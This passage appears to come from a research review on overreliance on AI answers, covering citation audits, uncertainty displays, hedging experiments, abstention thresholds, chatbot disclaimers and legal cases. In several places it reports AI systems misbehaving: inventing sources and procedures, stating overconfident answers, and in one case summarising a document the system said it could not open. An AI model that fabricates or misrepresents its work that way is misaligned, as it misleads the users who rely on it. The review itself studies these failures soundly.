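These results are the main evidence against the view that explanations cannot reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, Bansal and colleagues used logic questions, where following an argument about a passage is about as hard as working through the passage.

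But the mazes were unusually favourable, because every wrong route crossed a wall and so the explanation always contained a visible error. By contrast, only three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. To find the mistake in the other nine, a reader would need outside knowledge, which a source can supply.

### Evidence beside the answer

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the answer. They recruited 208 people online and gave each person eight claims from fact-checking websites, with up to five minutes per claim. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, gave a verdict of true or false on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose to use the verdict or do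 more research.

One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict that pointed to passages in the documents. A third saw an explanation of the certainty, for example that two passages conflicted.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
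| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Overall, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This 38-point gap is much wider than in the experiments with Theta and the exam problems, though here people could also choose more research when unsure. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they used wrong verdicts. They used more verdicts when the model's certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%), even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty did not predict correctness.

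Participants said they had based their decision on the evidence in 67.8% of cases, on the explanation in 51.8% and on the certainty in 31.0%. Of the 208 participants, 205 opened at least one document.

The results suggest that explanations do less harm when readers can also see the evidence. The results don't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. People who saw explanations also opened fewer documents, which could matter more if the explanations misrepresented the documents. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and hid where they came from. Some participants then looked for other signs of reliability and trusted documents that contained statistics.

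### Matching each claim to a passage

Two short documents are easy to read, but the support for one sentence of an answer may be buried in a long scientific paper. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a system that looks for it in three steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each paper into short claims, and a measure of similarity finds the sentences in the paper that support each claim.
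2. When a user asks a question, one model answers it and another splits the answer into claims.
3. A model selects the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question and pairs them with claims in the answer that have the same meaning.

The interface shows matched claims in teal and, in red, relevant claims that are in the papers but missing from the answer. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions. The matching is imperfect. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the claim-extraction method found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

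Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. The participants edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. They had about 20 minutes for each draft. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (edits / length of the longer version)

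Edits are words added, removed or replaced, not counting common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing.

PaperTrail lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but reliance was almost the same (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without). Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Many complained about the lack of time and the slow responses, which took about 90 seconds on average. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more.

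This result fits the idea that people skip checks that take too much effort. But the study didn't count the errors people found or corrected. Someone who checked a draft carefully and found nothing wrong would get the same score as someone who never checked, so the result doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help people catch mistakes.

### How a citation can fail

All of these systems assume that the source is real and relevant. In practice, a citation can fail in three ways.

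| Problem | Without opening the link | After opening the link |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A normal-looking reference or address | An error page or no such document |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A real source, usually on the right topic | Nothing on the point, which may take a full reading to confirm |
| The source contradicts the claim | A real source on the right topic | A passage that gives a different answer |

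The citations in *Mata* included *Varghese*, a case that didn't exist, and *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about something else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot described a refund rule and linked to a page that contradicted it.

A reader who doesn't open the link can notice that a source is missing, plainly off topic or from a disreputable site. Otherwise, only someone who already knows the source is likely to spot any of the three problems.

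When a reliable source contradicts a claim, the reader can conclude that the claim is wrong, but a claim that the source doesn't mention may still be true.

### How often sources fail to support the answer

In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports an audit of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. One in nine claims had no support in the sources.

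The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a separate analysis of 4,326 searches, which the start-up Oumi did for the *New York Times*. When Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of those correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the linked sources also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi used its own software to judge whether the sources supported each answer, and Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

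The two audits' results are closer than they look because one audit counts claims and the other counts whole answers. If each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about half of six-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi's figures also show that missing support is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Of 100 answers with Gemini 3, 91 were right, but about 51 of those lacked full support. Even if all nine wrong answers also lacked full support, they would make up only 15% of the roughly 60 answers without it. The same calculation for Gemini 2 gives at most 32%.

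*Deep research* tools, which search many web pages and write a long report, have a similar problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such reports. They checked whether each link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the report's claims. The table shows five of the models, all older than today's best.

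| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checked whether a link led to a relevant page would nearly always be reassured. But as the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

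The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If a paragraph had a single citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even though it may not have been meant for all of them. They also counted a fact as unsupported whether the page contradicted it, left it out or was unclear, so the results don't show how often a reader would find a contradiction.

In biomedical research, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) distinguishes citations that support part of a claim from those that support none of it. Almost all the citations from the three models it tested were to real papers. Of 4,649 such citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. The last figure was 10.6% when a second model did the grading. There was no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and how well grounded the rest of the answer was, so readers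 could infer little about the whole answer from one bad citation.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives examples of real sources cited for the wrong claims. In one, a research tool invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands, and cited a real page of the official documentation that didn't contain those commands. In another, it cited an OECD report for statistics that had come from other documents. Unlike the invented procedure, this error wouldn't mislead a reader about the facts, only about where to check them.

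News questions produced many failures of this kind in 2025. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written them. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported in its summary of the same title that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The assistants have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to their current error rates.

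### Invented links

Software can catch many invented sources without reading them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether links from ten models and research tools opened. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Some of those may have been real pages that the archive had missed.

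The researchers then gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a program that makes these checks, so the models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. Dead links fell to under 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. However, an audit found most of these pages were accessible in an ordinary browser.

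A link checker is an easy and effective way to catch citations to pages that don't exist, but it leaves the harder problem of whether a real page supports the claim. It also removes the errors that a reader could spot with one click, so most of the bad citations that remain take some reading to detect.

### How rarely people open links

Few people do that reading. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people opened links between 10% and 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for some health questions. If readers open a quarter of the links and are no more likely to open the bad ones, they leave three-quarters of the bad ones unchecked. Participants in experiments know they have to judge the answers, so people may open even fewer links in everyday use.

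The rate was much higher in Warren and colleagues' own experiment, perhaps because participants could read the documents without leaving the page. The fact-checking task may also have made them more careful.

A developer could also print the relevant passage next to each claim. Readers would then see many contradictions without clicking, and they would notice an irrelevant passage more easily than missing support in a long document. But a genuine passage can still mislead when it is taken out of context, as Warren and colleagues warn.

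## Does showing uncertainty help more than explaining?

Sources help only the readers who open them. A statement of uncertainty, such as "60% sure" or "I'm not certain, but", is part of the answer and takes a second to read. People readily respond to such statements, but whether they then make better decisions depends on how well the stated uncertainty predicts errors and on what they can do once they doubt an answer.

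An experiment from before chatbots shows the difference between responding and deciding well. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 people eight facts from US census data about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own guess and an AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the AI's real accuracy.

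When people weren't shown the AI's confidence score, they chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Showing the score made them choose the prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. So people's trust shifted in the right direction, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

Part of the reason is that the question had only two possible answers. A calibrated model's confidence in its answer never falls below 50%, because it would then pick the other one. The confidence score alone therefore never gives users a reason to choose the other answer, and overruling the AI helps only if they have information it lacks. These participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than it at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the AI were hard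 for them too. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, by contrast, people and the AI were about equally accurate alone and did better together, so their mistakes must have differed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the confidence score with an explanation, a bar chart showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. People who saw the chart trusted the AI about equally at every level of confidence, as if they had seen no explanation, and their accuracy didn't improve. This favours showing confidence over explaining, but only nine people saw the charts.

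### Poor signals and misread ones

An uncertainty display can fail because the answers it marks as doubtful are no more likely to be wrong than the others. It can also fail when the marks are accurate, because people overlook or misread them. A developer would fix the first problem by measuring uncertainty better and the second by changing the display.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and adds a hedge such as "I'm not sure" to 25 of the 100. People accept 90% of the plain answers and 50% of the hedged ones. If the system hedges well, 15 of the hedged answers are wrong and 10 are right. If it hedges at random, five are wrong and 20 are right.

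| Hedges | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| Good, and people heed them | 68 | 12 |
| Random, and people heed them | 64 | 16 |
| Good, but people ignore them | 72 | 18 |

With good hedges, people lose four right answers and avoid six wrong ones, while with random hedges they lose eight and avoid two. An experimenter who learns only that people still accept most of the wrong answers can't tell whether the hedges were random or people ignored them. Distinguishing the two requires measuring, on the same answers, how well the signal separates right from wrong and how people's acceptance changes with it. Zhang and colleagues had both measurements and found that the signal was good, and that people followed it but had no better answers of their own.

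### Confidence that doesn't reach the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative study of this kind on language models. It examines how much of a model's own confidence its explanation conveys to readers.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they used the probability the model gave to its answer being true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. Participants never saw these probabilities. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated expected calibration error and AUROC for both the model's probabilities and the participants' estimates. They call the difference in calibration error the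 calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

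In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length. Another 179 people each saw a mixture of these versions. Their estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length: long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, earned higher estimates than short ones, and short ones earned higher estimates than a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Yet the extra text didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. (Both figures are low because the models used each wording equally often whatever their real confidence.)

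The researchers then used the existing responses to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that.

| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
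|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Matching closed about one-third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average AUROC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations. In a further experiment, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, which gave AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

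This study makes it possible to distinguish a poor signal from one that users misread. The models had useful information about their likely errors, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it.

People infer a level of confidence from any explanation, even if the developer didn't intend to convey one, and a long, fluent explanation without hedges suggests high confidence. If the wording matches the model's measured confidence, the explanation conveys that confidence instead of an accidental impression that competes with it.

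GPT-3.5 can produce reasons for whatever level of confidence the prompt sets, so the level has to come from a measurement outside the text. For example, it correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. When prompted to be sure, it justified the same answer with the conservation of momentum.

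Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that one of four options is doubtful still has to find the right one among the other three. As in the census experiment, participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do that, and a warning would have helped them more if they could have looked the answer up.

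### How people read "I'm not sure"

Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on trivia answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though a developer might treat the two phrases as equivalent. The extremes are probably exaggerated, because the task was a simulation without real model answers, so people had little besides the phrase to go on.

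Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in fuller answers. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people in four groups answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions, and the fourth had no AI. Participants could use any source, including the AI's links. For one of the groups with AI, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third saw the answers without hedges.

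People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong AI answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is some reason to prefer first-person hedges, but it doesn't prove they work better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge may not itself be significant.

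The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. When half of a system's yes-or-no answers are wrong, rejecting some of them at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average. The gain must therefore have come from what people did once they doubted an answer, such as reading a source or thinking harder. The experiment is good evidence that people read a hedge as a warning, but because placement was random, it can't show how much hedges would help if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

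### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again.

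One group saw the plain advice. A second saw advice that always ended with the same reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with the model's low-probability words coloured, red for those below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without naming it, or set out a calculation without the last step.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as "unhelpful" if it was wrong, even if the person's own answer was wrong too. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates with the signal detection formulas. A negative bias means a tendency to accept advice.

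| Advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

People followed less unhelpful advice in all three groups, most clearly with highlighting and withheld answers. But people in those two groups also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice. Highlighting mostly made people more reluctant to follow advice and barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (from 1.17 to 1.62, p = 0.04), and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

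It is odd that the disclaimer did best, because it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have led people to examine the advice more carefully. The effect may not last, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

The effect also did not carry over to the jars, where none of the three measures improved the ratio significantly. When the final figure was withheld, people had to do a sum to find out what the advice was, and many seem not to have done it. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 67% of the helpful advice, down from 91%, and 57% of the unhelpful advice, down from 85%.

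The weak result for highlighting has two possible causes. The highlighting may not have marked errors well, since a word can have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. The study didn't measure whether wrong advice contained more highlighted words than right advice. Participants may also have misread the colours, since they weren't told that the colours came from word probabilities. People who saw highlighting did rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting.

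### Whole answers, steps or words

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. More detail seems an obvious improvement, but Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that it can have unwanted effects. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it. They all saw the same answers, but the uncertainty display differed between four groups of 48:

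- One group saw no uncertainty.
- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- One saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the main claim linked to arguments for and against it and a score on each.
- One saw the text shaded in red, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
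|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words was meant to make people cautious, but it raised agreement by nearly six points for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, so even a wrong answer has little shading. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

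The diagram of steps left agreement unchanged, but people who saw it opened fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no uncertainty. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. The published figures for link clicks are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is unclear. The researchers suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a form of checking. That is worrying because the model produced both the diagram and the answer. However, people who saw the diagram searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%).

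Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the whole-answer score and the diagram made people less confident in their own final answers. That may be reasonable, since about a third of those answers were wrong.

We can't tell from the study why the displays failed to improve accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues made sure the three displays didn't obviously contradict one another, but they deliberately didn't select scores for quality, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. They also didn't report how well the scores separated the four right answers from the four wrong ones, and eight answers would be too few to measure this. One participant complained that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". If that was generally true, participants may have read the displays correctly but learned little because the scores were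 a poor guide to which answers were right. The questions were also so hard that even people who searched the web often failed to find the right answer.

### Experts who can compare two AIs

Most of these experiments tested people who knew little about the questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

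One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first AI answered carbon with 93% confidence. It had used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. The second correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept that answer. Different people had built the two systems, so their confidence scores weren't on the same scale.

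More generally, when the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence worked little better than chance. The teams seem to have noticed, because confidence only weakly predicted whether they changed their answers. An observer who watched recordings of the games found that teams cited the scores as their reason only about 2% of the time when they revised an answer, and those choices were right only about half the time. This evidence suggests that the scores were a poor signal and that people were right to ignore them.

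Explanations changed how much weight players gave the AIs' confidence scores. In one round, an AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited a clue in the question, and correctly switched to that AI's answer. Overall, explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

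Although the confidence signal in this study was poor, the explanations contained useful information that the players missed. Gor and colleagues tested 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted a correct answer and which predicted the players' choice. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation showed understanding of the question, and these ratings predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. More superficial features predicted the players' choices, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70% accuracy) or resembled the question's wording (66%), but these features were weak guides to correctness. Only the use of specific evidence ranked among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

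These observations come from a competition, not a controlled comparison, so the AIs that gave better explanations may also have been more accurate or faced easier questions. The players soon found out whether each answer was right, an advantage most chatbot users lack. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end.

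## What warnings do deployed systems give, and what does the law require?

Few of the signals researchers have tested reach users of ordinary chatbots. The main assistants show a general notice that they make mistakes, links with some answers, and often a summary of the model's reasoning. Sometimes the model declines to answer. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's help pages about errors and sources don't describe a confidence figure for each answer. The commercial model Jev does give a probability with every choice, but it picks between fixed options and isn't a general assistant.

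### What users see

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can get dates wrong, invent quotes and studies, and express high confidence in incorrect answers. It advises users to verify quotes, data and references, and to open the linked sources when accuracy matters. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* similarly advises users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to read the pages Claude cites, which may contain context it left out.

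BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the notice that stays at the foot of every Gemini conversation: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Some Gemini answers also have a button that opens a list of links. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says that these may include content that is only related to parts of the answer, and that some answers have no links at all. Users therefore can't conclude that a linked page supports the answer, or that an answer without links is wrong. Asking Gemini where a claim came from may not help either, because Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

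In 2024, Google offered something closer to a warning. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that ran a web search on the statements in an answer and coloured them green if it found similar content, or orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Statements stayed uncoloured if there was too little information to judge them or they weren't meant as facts.

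The colours varied by statement and were based on evidence from outside the model. But orange could mean either a contradiction or a lack of evidence, which are very different reasons for doubt. Users also had to press the button to see any colour, so the feature helped only people who had already thought of checking. Google's current page on sources doesn't mention the feature.

Palod and colleagues pointed out that users usually see only a summary of a model's reasoning. TechIssuesToday reported that developers complained when Google replaced the full reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for building with Gemini. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product, accepted that the full text was valuable and described the change as experimental. A summary can leave out a detail that would have warned the reader, such as the model's reliance on a hint in the prompt.

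Abstention does depend on the particular question. But the model that leads the AA-Omniscience test still gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining in more than half of the cases where it lacks the right one.

### Why a constant notice can't mark an error

A notice that appears under every answer can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a model that always states 95% confidence.

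A general warning can still help someone who thought the system was never wrong, because it may convince them that checking is worth the effort. But it applies equally to every answer, and it gives no error rate that users could use to decide how much to check. OpenAI's advice to check when accuracy matters is more practical because users know what is at stake, although high stakes don't make an answer more likely to be wrong.

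Experiments suggest that such notices do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task. Its main concern is chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, patients, students or staff. General warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another study, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested seemed to help with logic questions but not with counting jellybeans.

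Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: whether people suspect that an answer needs checking, whether they check it, and whether they use it. Nearly all of the 18 studies measured use, but only two examined suspicion and six examined checking, so they seldom show why a warning failed. People may have overlooked the warning, doubted the answer but decided that checking was too much trouble, or checked and missed the error. Each problem would need a different remedy.

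Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a 2023 study covering three kinds of task, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. An airline whose chatbot often gets refunds wrong could put a warning only on answers about refunds. This would still be a rough signal, because most of those answers might be right, but it would at least mark some answers as riskier than others. But the evidence is thin. None of the studies compared how carefully people check different kinds of content, and few tested an organisation's own chatbot in real use.

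Users still need help even when the model is more accurate. In one study in the review, 1,298 people tried to identify medical conditions from descriptions, some with help from GPT-4o or another model of that generation. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would.

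### When a model should decline to answer

A developer can also have the model hold back answers that are too likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer costs c, and declining to answer scores 0. As in the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, the model should answer only when its expected score, p − (1 − p) × c, is above zero. With p as the probability of being right, that means

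p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%.

The rule fails if the model's confidence is inflated. Take a model that states 98% for its answers but is right 82% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's record in Sánchez's audit before any correction for grading mistakes. With c = 9, every answer passes the 90% threshold. The average scores are

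expected from stated confidence: 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80

actual: 0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.80

The model appears to gain 0.80 per answer but actually loses 0.80, so declining every question would have been better. Correcting its stated confidence from 98% to 82% would stop the loss, but only because the model would then decline every question.

Even a fairly well-calibrated model can fail to meet a strict threshold. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5's answers with at least 90% confidence would have gained an average of 0.48 each when the folder held only relevant documents, but lost an average of 0.11 each when it held everything. A developer who had set the cut-off using only the relevant documents would have found it too low for the full folder.

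The cost c also depends on the user. A wrong birthday is usually a nuisance, while a wrong drug dose can kill someone, so a general assistant that uses one threshold will be too strict on some questions and too lax on others.

### Sending doubtful answers to a person

An organisation with staff has another option, which is to pass doubtful answers to an employee. Suppose the employee always gets the answer right and the review costs k, on the same scale as the other scores. Sending the answer for review then yields 1 − k, and the model should answer alone only when

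p > 1 − k / (1 + c)

With c = 9 and a penalty of 0.5 for a review, the threshold is 95%. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 raises the threshold to 99%, because the penalty for asking a person is then small compared with the risk. A penalty of 1 cancels the entire gain from a right answer, so the threshold falls to 90%, the same as for declining.

Routing answers to human review depends on the same signal as a warning would. If only answers below 95% confidence go to review, a system that assigns 98% confidence to every answer would send none. With the flag from the earlier worked example, staff would review 135 answers to find 40 errors, and 10 errors would still reach customers.

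An employee who reviews a fluent draft and its explanation may also accept a mistake, as many participants in the experiments did. Reviewers might do better if they worked out their own answer before reading the model's, but that would make each review more expensive. Blanchard and colleagues mention human review as one way to stop errors before they reach users, but give no figures for how well it works.

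### Liability for an answer without a warning

Courts have mostly dealt with wrong chatbot answers under older laws on careless or false statements. One of the best-known examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada web page that excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied for the reduction within days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

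Air Canada's defence relied on the fact that the correct information was one click away. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part against another. It had also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

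The decision doesn't settle what effect a clear disclaimer would have had. Air Canada referred to terms in its contract but didn't submit them, and it didn't say what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in a Georgia case of May 2025, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, pasted passages from a legal complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT said it could not open the document, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl was connected with the group that brought the suit, and he knew within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

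The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone at fault under the stricter test for public figures. He had also suffered no damage, as he admitted. The disclaimers supported the first two grounds because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt the answer and were evidence that OpenAI had taken care. The judge also declined to treat releasing a product known to make mistakes as negligent in itself.

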